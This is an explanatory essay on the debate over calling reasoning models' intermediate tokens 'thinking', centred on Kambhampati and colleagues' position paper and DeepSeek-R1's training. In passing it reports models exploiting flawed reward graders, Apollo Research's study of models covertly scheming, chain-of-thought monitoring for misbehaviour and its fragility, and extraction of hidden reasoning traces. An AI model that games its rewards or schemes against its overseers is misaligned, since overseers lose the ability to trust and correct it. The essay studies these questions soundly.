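# The argument against reading a language model's intermediate tokens as humanlike thinking

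## What intermediate tokens are and how models come to produce them

Intermediate tokens are the text a language model generates between receiving a question and giving its final answer. Since late 2024, AI companies have trained models to produce a lot of this text, sometimes tens of thousands of words for a single problem, and they market these models as reasoning models. The intermediate tokens from one complete run on a question are called a trace. Much of this text reads like scratch paper, with equations, substitutions, the word "wait" and fresh starts. Developers call it "thinking" or a "chain of thought".

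Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argues that these names do harm. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) urge researchers to stop describing intermediate tokens as thoughts. The paper first circulated in 2025, and a revised version appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning. To judge their advice, readers need to know something about where the text comes from.

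### One token at a time

A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Given a sequence of tokens x₁, …, xₜ, a language model computes p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ), the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the end of the sequence, and the model runs again on the longer sequence. Repeating these steps produces the trace and then the answer.

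The model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed while it generates text. In a standard model, only the text changes from one step to the next. (Software usually stores some calculations to save time, but it could recompute all of them from the text.) So, as Kambhampati and colleagues point out, when a model emits "aha", the next step differs from the previous one only in that the text now includes that token.

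Because the answer comes last, its probabilities depend on the question and on every token of the trace. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for that feature of its Claude models, gives the example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. Euclid's method is to divide and keep the remainders. Dividing 1071 by 462 leaves 147, dividing 462 by 147 leaves 21, and dividing 147 by 21 leaves no remainder, so the answer is 21. A model that answers immediately has to reach 21 without writing down any intermediate results. If it first writes "147", it can compute the next remainder from text that already contains that number.

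That is the intuitive account of why traces help, and it may well be right for this example. But any added text, sensible or not, changes the probabilities of what follows, so a trace could in principle make the right answer more likely without working as a calculation.

Some recent models may fit the token-by-token description less well. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth". In the research literature, that term means running the same layers of a network several times before producing a token, which lets a model do more computation without writing more text.

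### From a prompt to a trained habit

The phrase "chain of thought" began as the name of a prompting technique. In 2022 researchers found that language models did better on logic and arithmetic if the user put worked examples in the prompt, or just added "Let's think step by step". A person wrote the chains in the worked examples, and the model continued in the same manner.

OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, made the technique something a model does without being prompted. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, taught o1 to use its chain of thought productively. o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics exam, with one attempt at each, while the earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. OpenAI did not publish its training method in detail. In January 2025, the Chinese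 company DeepSeek published a detailed account of how it trained its own model, R1, which has been the standard case for researchers ever since.

"Chain of thought" had originally referred to steps that a person wrote for a model to follow, but by then it referred to text that the model generated because training had made such text likely.

### The training loop

Training starts from a base model, a model that has learned only to predict text from a very large collection of it. DeepSeek made two reasoning models from the same base model. The simpler one, R1-Zero, went straight from there into reinforcement learning, a recipe now known as zero-RL. The company's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes the procedure:

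1. A program places a question in a fixed template, which asks for a reasoning process inside one pair of tags and an answer inside another.
2. The current model generates 16 responses to the question, each with its own trace and answer. They differ because the sampling is random. A response could run to 32,768 tokens for most of the training and to twice that near the end.
3. A program checks each answer. In mathematics it compares the final result with the known one, and for code it runs a set of tests. A correct answer earns a reward. A separate reward, with equal weight, goes to responses that use the tags properly.
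4. An algorithm adjusts the weights so that the better responses become more likely and the worse ones less likely.

Each training step covers 32 questions, and R1-Zero went through 10,400 steps. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The algorithm in the last step is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. It scores each response against the others for the same question:

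A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here r is the response's reward. Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are correct, that a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and that all 16 responses use the tags properly. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all 16 are wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO also limits how much one update can change the probabilities, and it penalises drift from an earlier copy of the model.

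This is outcome-based reinforcement learning, in which the reward depends on the final answer and not on the content of the trace. Nobody reads the trace during this loop, and programs check it only for the tags. The score applies to the whole response, so a sound deduction, a blunder and the word "wait" all get the same credit if they occur in the same successful response. A trace in which two mistakes cancel out gets the same reward as a flawless one, while a careful derivation with a slip in the last line gets as little as nonsense.

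Training still shapes the intermediate steps indirectly. It favours sound steps if they make correct answers more likely, but it also favours any other feature of the text that works equally well, because the reward is the same in both cases.

DeepSeek chose this design because it had found that models exploit the flaws of a learned grader during large-scale training, and because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit the model. R1-Zero's traces included what DeepSeek called an "aha moment", a passage where the text breaks off and starts the problem over.

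### Training on traces directly

Supervised fine-tuning is the other common way to get a model to produce traces. The developer collects examples, each with a problem, a trace and a solution, and trains the model to predict the trace and solution one token at a time. The model learns to write text that looks like these examples, whatever they contain.

The examples can come from people, from a conventional search program that logs its own steps, or from another language model. Developers then filter them. Some have kept only traces in which every step is correct. An easier and more popular filter keeps any trace that ends in a correct answer, so, like outcome-based reinforcement learning, it doesn't check the steps in between. Even perfect examples don't guarantee that the model will write correct steps on a new problem, because imitation rewards resemblance to the examples, and an incorrect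 step can resemble a correct one.

Unlike R1-Zero, the finished R1 went through both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek first fine-tuned R1 on thousands of examples in a conversational, humanlike style. During reinforcement learning, it added a reward for the share of words in the target language, which slightly reduced accuracy. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the model again, on about 800,000 samples according to a later revision of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). In the last stage, a learned grader for harmful content scored the whole response, including the trace, while the grader for helpfulness scored only the final part.

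DeepSeek's training shaped the language and tone of R1's traces, and the friendly first-person style that strikes many readers comes partly from that training. None of the rewards measured whether one step followed from another.

### Traces, summaries, explanations and tool calls

People use "thinking" for several kinds of text that have little in common. In Anthropic's example about the common divisor, the user can see two accounts of the same calculation, neither of which is the trace. A short passage labeled "thinking" lists the three divisions, and the answer below it explains Euclid's method. The user receives the trace itself only as an encrypted copy, which Anthropic's servers can decrypt but the user cannot read. A different model writes the short passage as a summary of the trace. The model that produced the trace never receives this summary, so the summary cannot have contributed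 to the answer.

If a user later asks a model how it reached its answer, the model generates new text with the question and the finished answer already in its context. Kambhampati and colleagues exclude both these later explanations and summaries from their argument, which concerns only the raw tokens.

The term "intermediate tokens" also excludes tool calls, which are outputs that make outside software do something. In a sample session in *Thinking Mode*, DeepSeek's documentation for its V4 models, a user asks about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou. The model writes in its trace that it needs the date first. It calls a function for the date, gets 19 April 2026, calls another function for the forecast on the 20th, and tells the user to expect clouds. The notes between these calls could have been in any language, or even gibberish, without the user knowing, but the date in the second call had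 to be correct and in the right format for the weather service to use it.

These categories are easy to confuse. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a well-known open problem in geometry. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at the company, said in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* that OpenAI had released the chain of thought and that anyone could look at it. OpenAI had in fact released a rewritten summary, which two human experts had produced with the help of another OpenAI model.

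### Who publishes raw traces

In late 2026 the three leading American developers all withhold their models' raw intermediate tokens. OpenAI says in its developer documentation that it does not expose raw reasoning tokens, though users can request a summary. Anthropic offers no setting that returns the raw text, omits even the summary by default on its current models, and warns that Claude may refuse requests to reproduce its reasoning in the answer. According to *Gemini thinking*, Google likewise offers only "thought summaries". All three companies charge users for the full trace, even though they withhold it.

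In 2024 OpenAI gave its reasons for hiding the raw chain of thought from users. It wanted to monitor the text for misbehaviour, which it believed meant not training the model to make the text presentable, and it did not want users to see the unpolished result. It also cited competitive advantage, which has since become a more prominent reason. In November 2026 it published *Combatting adversarial distillation*, a document on how it stops outsiders from training their own models on its output. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports from that document that attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. The OpenAI document also reports that student models learned more from exact traces than from summaries. The exact text therefore contains something useful to another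 model that a summary loses, but the comparison does not show whether this is finer detail in the argument or a pattern in the wording.

DeepSeek returns the trace to the user in a separate field from the answer. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose weights are free to download, can also read everything it generates. LightLLM's *Reasoning Parser*, documentation for a program that runs such models, shows that DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 write the trace as ordinary text between tags. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models also make their traces readable.

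Outside researchers can count the hidden tokens of a commercial model, because OpenAI and Google report the number with each response, but they cannot read or edit them. To test how altering a trace affects the answer, they need an open model or a small one they train themselves. Most of the evidence in this dispute comes from such models, and the researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed, including critics, conceded that it may not always apply to the strongest commercial systems.

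### Three separate questions

Arguments about reasoning models tend to conflate three properties of intermediate tokens that can vary independently: whether they improve the model's answers, whether they mean what they appear to mean, and whether they resemble human thought.

Both sides of the debate agree that intermediate tokens help. Kambhampati and colleagues call the improvement "beyond dispute", and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that "it works". The exam scores of o1 and R1-Zero also suggest that the tokens help, but those scores reflect better weights as well as longer traces, so they do not isolate the text's contribution.

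Whether the tokens can be taken at face value is a harder question, partly because it covers two properties. A trace is valid if its steps are correct and lead to the answer given, and faithful if it reflects the computation that actually produced the answer. A valid proof can be unfaithful if the model's answer was in effect fixed before the first line, while a trace full of errors can faithfully record a bad method that happened to reach the right answer. Mitchell doubts the faithfulness of much of this text, and adds that a lot of it can be deleted without loss.

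Whether a trace resembles human thought is also a separate question from whether it is accurate. A route-finding program's log accurately lists the squares of a maze in the order the program examined them, but it does not read like a person thinking. A trace full of "hmm" and "let me check" does sound like a person, but those phrases are not evidence that any checking took place.

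## The case for calling it thinking

DeepSeek's researchers had a reason for taking such phrases as evidence of reconsideration. They rewarded R1-Zero only for correct answers and proper tags, and they left instructions to reflect or follow a particular strategy out of its template to see what the model would do without them. The traces came to include reflection anyway, and the case for calling intermediate tokens "thinking" starts from that observation.

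### The passage from R1-Zero

The example that *DeepSeek-R1* made famous comes from a version of R1-Zero partway through training. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of this equation, where a > 1:

√(a − √(a + x)) = x

In its trace, the model squares both sides, isolates the remaining root and squares again. That gives a fourth-degree equation in x:

x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0

A little later the model interrupts its algebra and writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." A proposal to re-evaluate the problem step by step follows, and the model goes back to the original equation and squares both sides again.

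There is a real insight to be had at this point. The equation is hard to solve for x, but it is only quadratic in a, and it factors:

(a − x² − x − 1)(a − x² + x) = 0

Both x and a − x² are square roots in the original problem, so neither can be negative. That rules out a = x² − x and leaves a = x² + x + 1. The only real solution is x = (−1 + √(4a − 3))/2, so this is also the sum. A person who spotted the quadratic might well say "aha". DeepSeek's printed excerpt ends as the model is about to square for the second time. It shows a restart but no discovery, and readers can't tell whether the restart led to the right answer.

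Besides this passage, DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero's average response grew during training from hundreds of tokens to thousands, though no reward favoured length. It described the growth as more "thinking time" and said that reflection and the exploration of alternatives appeared along with it. In a later revision of the paper, the team counted ten words that three people had picked as signs of reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "however", "but" and "check". The count rose five- to sevenfold over training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

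These counts are totals rather than rates, so longer responses would raise them even if the style of the text stayed the same. A higher length limit may also explain the late spike. DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, and response length and accuracy both jumped at that point, according to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the report. R1-Zero's traces came to contain many more reflective words, but the counts can't distinguish a new habit of reflection from the effect of longer responses.

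### How DeepSeek changed its wording

DeepSeek released its preprint in January 2025, and *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version that September. The results are largely the same, but the team described them more cautiously the second time.

| Subject | Preprint | *Nature* version |
|---|---|---|
| The "aha moment" | The model "learns to allocate more thinking time" | "a sudden increase in the use of the word 'wait'" |
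| Where reflection comes from | Such behaviours "arise spontaneously" | They "seemed to emerge organically" |
| What reinforcement learning could unlock | "new levels of intelligence in artificial systems" | "higher levels of capabilities in LLMs" |
| Longer responses | "more thinking time" | "more thinking time" |

The team toned down its anthropomorphic descriptions in response to referees' comments, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported. Kambhampati was one of the referees, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide*, though neither article credits the change to him in particular. The team also dropped a sentence that called the passage an aha moment "for the model". It kept the caption under the example, where it wrote that the model "learns to rethink using an anthropomorphic tone".

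The *Nature* version uses "aha moment" for both a passage in a single trace, printed as an example, and a change in word frequency over thousands of training steps, described in the text beside it. Training could make "wait" more common without any particular "wait" marking a realisation, so the change in frequency does not confirm DeepSeek's reading of the example.

The bolder reading had already spread by then and has lasted. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes a "striking" moment when the model spontaneously learns to pause and re-evaluate its reasoning.

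### Three claims behind one word

People who call a trace "thinking" may be making any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

Some people use "thinking" only as a convenient label for the text a model produces before its answer. The Quanta Magazine essay, which expresses many of the critics' doubts, compares this use to "horsepower", a word people can use without believing that an engine contains horses. A label needs no evidence, but it can mislead people who take it literally.

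Others make a functional claim, that the steps do for the model what similar steps do for a person. In the common divisor example, a person writes down the remainder 147 to use it in the next division. If the model uses its own "147" in the same way, the functional claim holds for that step. The claim requires that the content of the trace affect the answer, so replacing 147 with a wrong number should usually lead to a wrong answer. The model need not be like a person in any other respect.

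The most ambitious claim is that the process leading to the model's answer resembles human thought. Good answers alone can't establish this, because very different processes can produce the same answer. Two of the researchers interviewed for the Quanta essay brought up chess, where a computer beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s by brute-force search, which is not how a grandmaster finds moves.

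DeepSeek's researchers wrote that reflection significantly enhances R1-Zero's reasoning. That can be true only if the reflective text, or whatever produces it, contributes to the answers, so DeepSeek needs the functional claim. The preprint's remark about new levels of intelligence suggests a grander claim, but the training results don't depend on it.

### "Thoughts" as a label

Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), a group based mostly at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, call R1's traces "thoughts" throughout *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*. But they explain in a footnote that they do not assume these are akin to human thoughts.

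They found that R1's traces follow a consistent pattern. A trace states the goal, breaks the problem into parts and works towards an interim answer. It then returns to the problem, often several times, before settling on a final answer. Early returns often set the problem up in a new way, while later ones tend to re-examine versions already tried, which they call "rumination". Phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively" often introduce these returns.

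This regularity gives some support to the functional claim. Reflective phrases in R1's traces tend to come where a second attempt begins, whereas purely decorative phrases could appear anywhere. But the pattern could have a simpler origin, since R1 may have learned the order of its steps from training examples. DeepSeek obtained some of the traces on which it first fine-tuned R1 by prompting models for detailed answers with reflection and verification, and human annotators refined the results. Marjanović and colleagues also took a preliminary look at other open models and found that Qwen3's traces resembled R1's but those of gpt-oss followed a very different pattern, so a model can evidently solve hard problems without this particular routine.

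R1 produced longer traces for sentences that human readers find hard to parse, which the group considered strongly reminiscent of human cognition. But some of their other results count against a close resemblance to people. R1 also went through long loops over simple control sentences that give people no trouble. When the researchers asked it to draw objects using text characters, it could identify the important parts but failed to put them together properly or improve from one draft to the next.

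### Arguments inside a trace

The most detailed defence of the functional claim compares a trace to a group discussion. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) start from evidence that groups often solve problems better when members hold different views and openly disagree. They propose that a reasoning model benefits similarly from generating several sides of an argument within one trace. They call this a "society of thought".

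To test the idea, the researchers gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and to conventional chat models, including, for each reasoning model, one built from the same base model. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled every trace for four conversational behaviours: asking a question and answering it, shifting perspective, setting conflicting views against each other, and reconciling them. It also labelled social roles, such as disagreeing or asking for suggestions. Its labels for both the behaviours and the roles agreed substantially with a human rater's.

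Longer texts have more room for all of these behaviours, and some problems invite them more than others. The researchers adjusted for both with a regression that can be written in simplified form as

y = αₚ + βR + γ log L

Here y is 1 if the behaviour occurs in a trace and 0 if it doesn't, R is 1 for the reasoning model and 0 for its conventional counterpart, and L is the length of the trace. αₚ accounts for effects specific to problem p. β is then the difference between the two models in how often the behaviour occurs.

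R1 scored 34.5 percentage points higher than its counterpart V3 for asking and answering questions, 21.3 points higher for shifts of perspective, and 19.1 points higher for reconciliation. QwQ led its counterpart by 29.3 to 45.9 points across the four behaviours. The conventional models scored low whatever their size. R1's traces were more conversational on harder problems.

One of the problems, from organic chemistry, illustrates the labeled behaviors. R1's trace contains an objection to its own assumption ("But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene") and another possible reaction, which is then dismissed as unlikely. V3's output follows a single line of reasoning with no such objections and ends with a wrong answer, described as "a reasonable estimate".

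The comparison shows that the two reasoning models write more conversational text. Kim and colleagues investigated in three ways whether the conversation also helps them. One was a statistical analysis, in which conversational behaviour accounted for part of the reasoning models' advantage in accuracy, some of it through "cognitive behaviours" such as backtracking, which Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues had studied earlier. That analysis is correlational, however, and the reasoning models differ from their counterparts in much more than conversational style.

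They also intervened in a smaller model trained on R1's outputs. They found a feature, a pattern of internal activity, associated with expressions of surprise in conversation. Strengthening that feature while the model generated text made its answers more accurate. This is causal evidence, but the intervention changed the model's internal activity as well as its words, so the gain could have come from that activity even if the model made no use of the words' meaning.

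For the last test, the researchers themselves trained two small models, each with about three billion parameters, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They rewarded only accuracy and format, yet self-questioning and shifts of perspective became more common. Models first fine-tuned on dialogue-like examples then improved faster than those fine-tuned on monologues, especially early in training.

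The training experiment is the best of this evidence because the researchers chose the form of the examples and could see what difference it made. It supports the view that a conversational form helps a small model learn, but it doesn't show how. An exchange of objections might help because the model responds to each objection, or because the format leads it to write out more candidate solutions, one of which turns out to be right. Removing the objections from finished traces, or replacing them with irrelevant ones, would help distinguish between these explanations.

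Kim and colleagues need only the functional claim. They leave open whether a model simulates a conversation directly or simulates a mind having one, and they call the similarity to human groups a "computational parallel". They also compare the model with a group of people arguing, so even a close match would not show that it works like one person thinking.

### "Like a human would"

Quanta's writer asked Bubeck whether OpenAI's proof in the unit distance problem had relied on anything besides the model's chain of thought, such as Lean, a program that checks proofs. Bubeck replied that "the model is reasoning like a human would", and that people don't use Lean when they reason.

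The achievement makes his statement considerably more persuasive. The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had long failed to solve it. The model solved it in one attempt, and it could not have copied the solution from its training data because the problem was open. Later steps in a long proof depend on earlier ones, and no outside program checked the model's steps for mistakes as it worked. The trace is the obvious place for the model to have kept its intermediate results. Reasoning models had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where people readily credit successful students with reasoning.

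In the best-known experiments on the other side, Apple researchers reported in 2025 that reasoning models failed on surprisingly simple puzzles. Bubeck also calls these results wrong, and blames a quirk in the training of now-obsolete models. He says models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem.

The proof is strong evidence that the model can, like mathematicians, find a correct argument that nobody had found before. It also makes the functional claim more plausible, since if the trace contributed nothing, the model would have had to discover the whole proof while writing the answer. The proof is much weaker evidence that the trace resembles human thinking, because its correctness does not depend on how the model found it. The absence of Lean rules out one unhuman aid but is little evidence of what happened inside the model. Readers cannot compare the raw trace with a mathematician's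 notes either, because OpenAI published a rewritten summary. Better evidence would compare how the work proceeds in models and in people, as some researchers have tried to do by comparing trace length with human response times.

Bubeck told Quanta that discussing what the models can do is more productive than arguing over why they can do it, and that OpenAI aims to solve important problems and speed up science. That requires correct answers, whether or not the model finds them as a person would.

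### How well people report their own thinking

A comparison with human thought also has to allow for how poorly people can describe their own thinking. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people misidentified the causes of their own behaviour. In one, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best, and they strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None of them mentioned its position when explaining their choice, and when asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often base their explanations on common ideas about what would be a sensible reason, rather than on observing what happened in their minds.

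Defenders of the word "thinking" can use this to ask that people and models be held to the same standard. The shoppers gave inaccurate explanations for their choice of stockings, but nobody concludes that they weren't thinking. Likewise, an inaccurate trace does not prove that a model isn't reasoning. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but accepting it means treating the trace as no better evidence of what the model did than the shoppers' explanations were of why they chose as they did.

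Critics can draw a different lesson from the same experiment. The shoppers gave fluent, plausible reasons that were wrong. A language model has learned from a great deal of text in which people give reasons, so it should be very good at producing plausible ones regardless of how it reached its answer. We also have evidence beyond their stated reasons that the shoppers think, while a model's trace is often the main evidence that it does.

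The parallel is imperfect for both sides because the shoppers gave their reasons after choosing. Those reasons are closest to a model's explanation of an answer it has already given, which Kambhampati and colleagues leave out of their argument. A trace comes before the answer and can affect it, much as one line of written working affects the next. Such working can be useful even if it poorly describes what went on in the writer's head.

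## What the critique claims and what it does not claim

In their position paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati and colleagues argue that treating these tokens as reasoning or thinking is wishful, has little concrete evidence behind it, creates false confidence, and "may be pushing the community into fruitless research directions". Because a trace reads like someone reasoning, readers assume that it shows how the model reached its answer. They object to this inference, but they don't dispute that written working can help a model with its next step.

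To anthropomorphise something is to attribute human qualities to it. The four charges against doing so can be judged separately. For instance, a name chosen in hope can turn out to be accurate and still lead users to trust wrong answers.

### Wishful names

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers named parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped to produce. A researcher might call a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND". The name wouldn't change how the loop runs, but it could lead people who read the program to believe that it understood something. McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics". In a passage that Quanta Magazine quotes, he advised the researcher to call the loop "G0034" instead, and then try to convince someone that G0034 carries out some part of understanding.

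According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, this was one of three mistakes the paper focused on. McDermott wrote harshly but ended by saying that people in other fields probably had faults just as bad.

Kambhampati and colleagues make the same complaint about "thoughts" and "reasoning traces", names they think reflect a desire for models to reason like people. Their complaint, like McDermott's about UNDERSTAND, is that whoever uses such a name owes evidence for it. McDermott wrote that the researcher was begging the question "until proven innocent", which allows that some program called UNDERSTAND might deserve the name. Similarly, the charge of wishfulness shows that calling a trace "thinking" is no evidence that the model thinks, but it leaves open whether the model does.

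The parallel is also imperfect, because the researchers McDermott criticised chose the misleading words themselves, whereas a reasoning model generates "wait" and "let me check" in its own text. Renaming the whole field "intermediate tokens" doesn't change the model's behaviour, just as renaming the loop wouldn't change the program's. But the words inside the trace are part of the model's input at every later step, so replacing "wait" with "G0034" there could change the answer. Only an experiment can show whether it does. A reader who opens the renamed field and finds "Wait, I made a mistake" is also still likely to read it as humanlike thinking.

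### How much evidence there is

On the paper's project page, Kambhampati and colleagues list the findings they think count against reading intermediate tokens as humanlike thinking. Models improve when researchers fine-tune them on incorrect or meaningless traces paired with correct answers. Outcome-based training doesn't check the steps. The length of a trace doesn't reliably show how hard the problem is. R1's wordy traces work best as training examples, although people find them the hardest to interpret, while traces that are verifiably correct and easy to read work worst.

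Models can improve from meaningless traces, and the critique claims that "this result should be impossible" if traces were "doing the reasoning". That claim goes too far, because the result shows that a model can improve without sensible traces, but a model that has sensible traces may still use them.

The paper's conclusion is more careful. The authors write that any readable meaning in the tokens "might be a fortuitous coincidence", because the training data contained similar explanations, and that the link between this meaning and the model's computation may be spurious. They add that no theory connects what the tokens mean to the final solution, beyond the fact that added text changes the probabilities of what follows.

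*Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points to mathematical work showing that generating extra tokens lets a model solve problems it could not solve in a single step, because the tokens provide additional computation and a lasting record of it. This work shows what a suitably built network can do with written intermediate results, but a trained network may do something else. The record also need not play the role in the model's computation that its English meaning suggests. So the theory makes it less surprising that a trace could work as a calculation, but it doesn't establish that R1's traces do.

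OpenAI's decision to hide o1's tokens is poor evidence that the raw text is not interpretable, though the project page presents it as an implicit admission of this. OpenAI planned to monitor the text for misbehaviour, which makes sense only if the text is at least partly interpretable. The paper itself gives the companies' reason for hiding tokens as "proprietary considerations".

### False confidence

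The charge of false confidence is about readers as much as models. Suppose that a model gets 70% of a set of questions right, and that its traces are equally convincing whether the answer is right or wrong. After a user reads a convincing trace, the chance that the answer is correct is still 70%, but the user will probably be more confident in it. The harm is greatest on questions whose answers people can't check for themselves, which are also the questions they most want help with.

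Even a faithful trace could have this effect if it were long and technical enough to impress a reader who couldn't follow it. Showing whether traces are faithful therefore can't prove or refute the charge. Testing it requires studies of what users do, which Kambhampati's group has since begun to run.

Researchers can be overconfident too. The safety lab Apollo Research studied scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals of its own. In the blog post *On Anthropomorphizing Token Traces*, a response to the 2025 version of the paper, Henning objects that the study treated traces as primary evidence of deception. Henning argues that if a trace has no causal connection to whatever the model has in place of intentions, the conclusions of such a study may be too strong.

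In the post, Henning goes further than the paper and concludes that people cannot rely on traces to audit a model's behaviour or ensure its honesty, that models trained to produce traces learn to talk about reasoning rather than to reason, and that looking inside a model's cognition may be fundamentally unachievable. The unreliability of traces supports only part of this. A trace that describes a plan to deceive would be worth following up even if many traces were misleading. Researchers can also look inside a model without relying on traces, by measuring and altering its internal activity directly.

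### Misdirected research

The critique also raises the concern that researchers try to make traces readable because they believe this improves models. It favors training the tokens purely for performance and building a separate component to explain answers to users.

The obvious example is DeepSeek's language reward for R1, which slightly reduced accuracy. This was not necessarily a mistake, since DeepSeek wanted text that people could read. The criticism would apply to a developer who expected a more readable trace to be more accurate.

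Pradeep Dasigi, who helped train open reasoning models at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Quanta Magazine that "we may be leaving some opportunities unexplored". Kambhampati went further and compared taking the meaning of traces seriously to believing in geocentrism or the ether. The paper's "may be pushing" is closer to what anyone can show at present, because the harm from a wrong metaphor lies largely in research that nobody has done.

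Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, tried to measure how widespread this way of writing is. They used a program that hides the name of a system in a sentence and computes which pronouns would fit the gap:

A = log [(P(he) + P(she)) / P(it)]

A sentence counts as anthropomorphic if A is above zero, which means a human pronoun fits better than "it". Ibrahim and Cheng counted an abstract if it had at least one such sentence. Among 158,847 computer science papers from 2023 and 2024, the share of these abstracts rose from 34% to 40%. In papers that mention large language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%.

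The measure detects phrasing, and researchers may write as if a model were a person without believing that it is one. It also counts "thinking" together with every other humanlike description. But it shows that such phrasing is common and growing, which Kambhampati and colleagues mostly assume.

Ibrahim and Cheng draw a milder conclusion from it. They agree that the analogy with human reasoning has narrowed research. It led people to assume, for example, that models should reason in ordinary language, when models might do better passing numerical states from step to step without turning them into words. But Ibrahim and Cheng also credit the analogy with inspiring chain-of-thought prompting. They advocate "a both-and, rather than an either-or approach" and say they don't want to eliminate anthropomorphism. This is a serious difficulty for the fourth charge, because the technique whose description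 Kambhampati and colleagues want to correct came partly from thinking about models as if they were people.

### From the 2025 version to the 2026 version

The version that Kambhampati, Stechly and colleagues circulated in May 2025 has the same main title and the same central accusation, that the anthropomorphic reading "isn't a harmless metaphor, and instead is quite dangerous". Other parts of the abstract changed. Kambhampati and colleagues first objected that words such as "thoughts" anthropomorphise "the model", but by 2026 they objected to anthropomorphising "the traces". They also added that people take the traces for "an interpretable window" through which the end user can see the model's thinking. The revised abstract ends with an appeal to the research community to stop anthropomorphising the traces.

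The critique concerns whether a user can learn how a model works by reading its trace. Experiments can address that question, whereas studying traces is unlikely to settle the much broader question of whether a model resembles a person.

The 2026 paper adds a discussion of AI agents, systems that use outside tools over many steps, and distinguishes their tool calls from the disputed tokens. This discussion draws on 2026 work by members of the group. The paper also adds, in its conclusion, a response to a July 2025 paper that called the monitoring of traces a new but fragile opportunity for AI safety. Kambhampati and colleagues take the word "fragile" as a concession to their side. It is only a partial concession, because calling a connection fragile implies that it exists.

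Less seems to have been removed. Atharva Gundawar, who was an author in 2025, is in the later paper's acknowledgements instead. According to Henning's post, the earlier version invoked Richard Feynman's "cargo cult science", research that has the outward forms of science without its honesty. The 2026 reference list still includes McDermott but not Feynman.

### What the authors do not claim

Readers who know only the title could easily attribute to the authors several views that they don't hold:

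- They don't deny that intermediate tokens raise accuracy. Asked about OpenAI's proof in the unit distance problem, Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine, "We are in wondrous times."
- They don't say that a trace can never have a meaning that people can interpret. Their position is that it doesn't have to have one.
- They don't object to research on how the tokens help the model. They propose an explanation of their own, in which the tokens work as an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely.
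- They don't apply the argument to later explanations, summaries, tool calls or the results that tools send back.

One model that reliably solves problems with meaningless traces is enough to prove that a trace "doesn't have to" be meaningful. But this claim supports only modest advice, because it is compatible with traces being sound 99% of the time or 1% of the time. A user deciding whether to believe a trace needs to know how often traces mislead, and in what circumstances.

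Excluding tool calls matters more as models do more of their work through tools. The text that an agent accumulates includes alternating stretches of the model's own intermediate tokens, its tool calls, and their results. Researchers often call all of it a "thinking trace". Kambhampati and colleagues point out that something outside the model has to be able to interpret a tool call, as with the date in the Hangzhou weather example. They describe a tool call as a commitment because, unlike a line of algebra that the model can simply abandon, some actions can't always be undone, such as deleting a file.

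So the argument does not apply to much of an agent's record. An investigator can read the tool calls and their results as a straightforward account of what the agent did. The notes between them, where the model states why it is making a call, are still open to doubt.

These exclusions are less clear on the project page, which cites as evidence the unreliability of after-the-fact explanations and the fact that OpenAI released only a summary for o1. Both concern text that the paper sets aside, and neither is evidence about raw intermediate tokens.

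### Humanlike or logical

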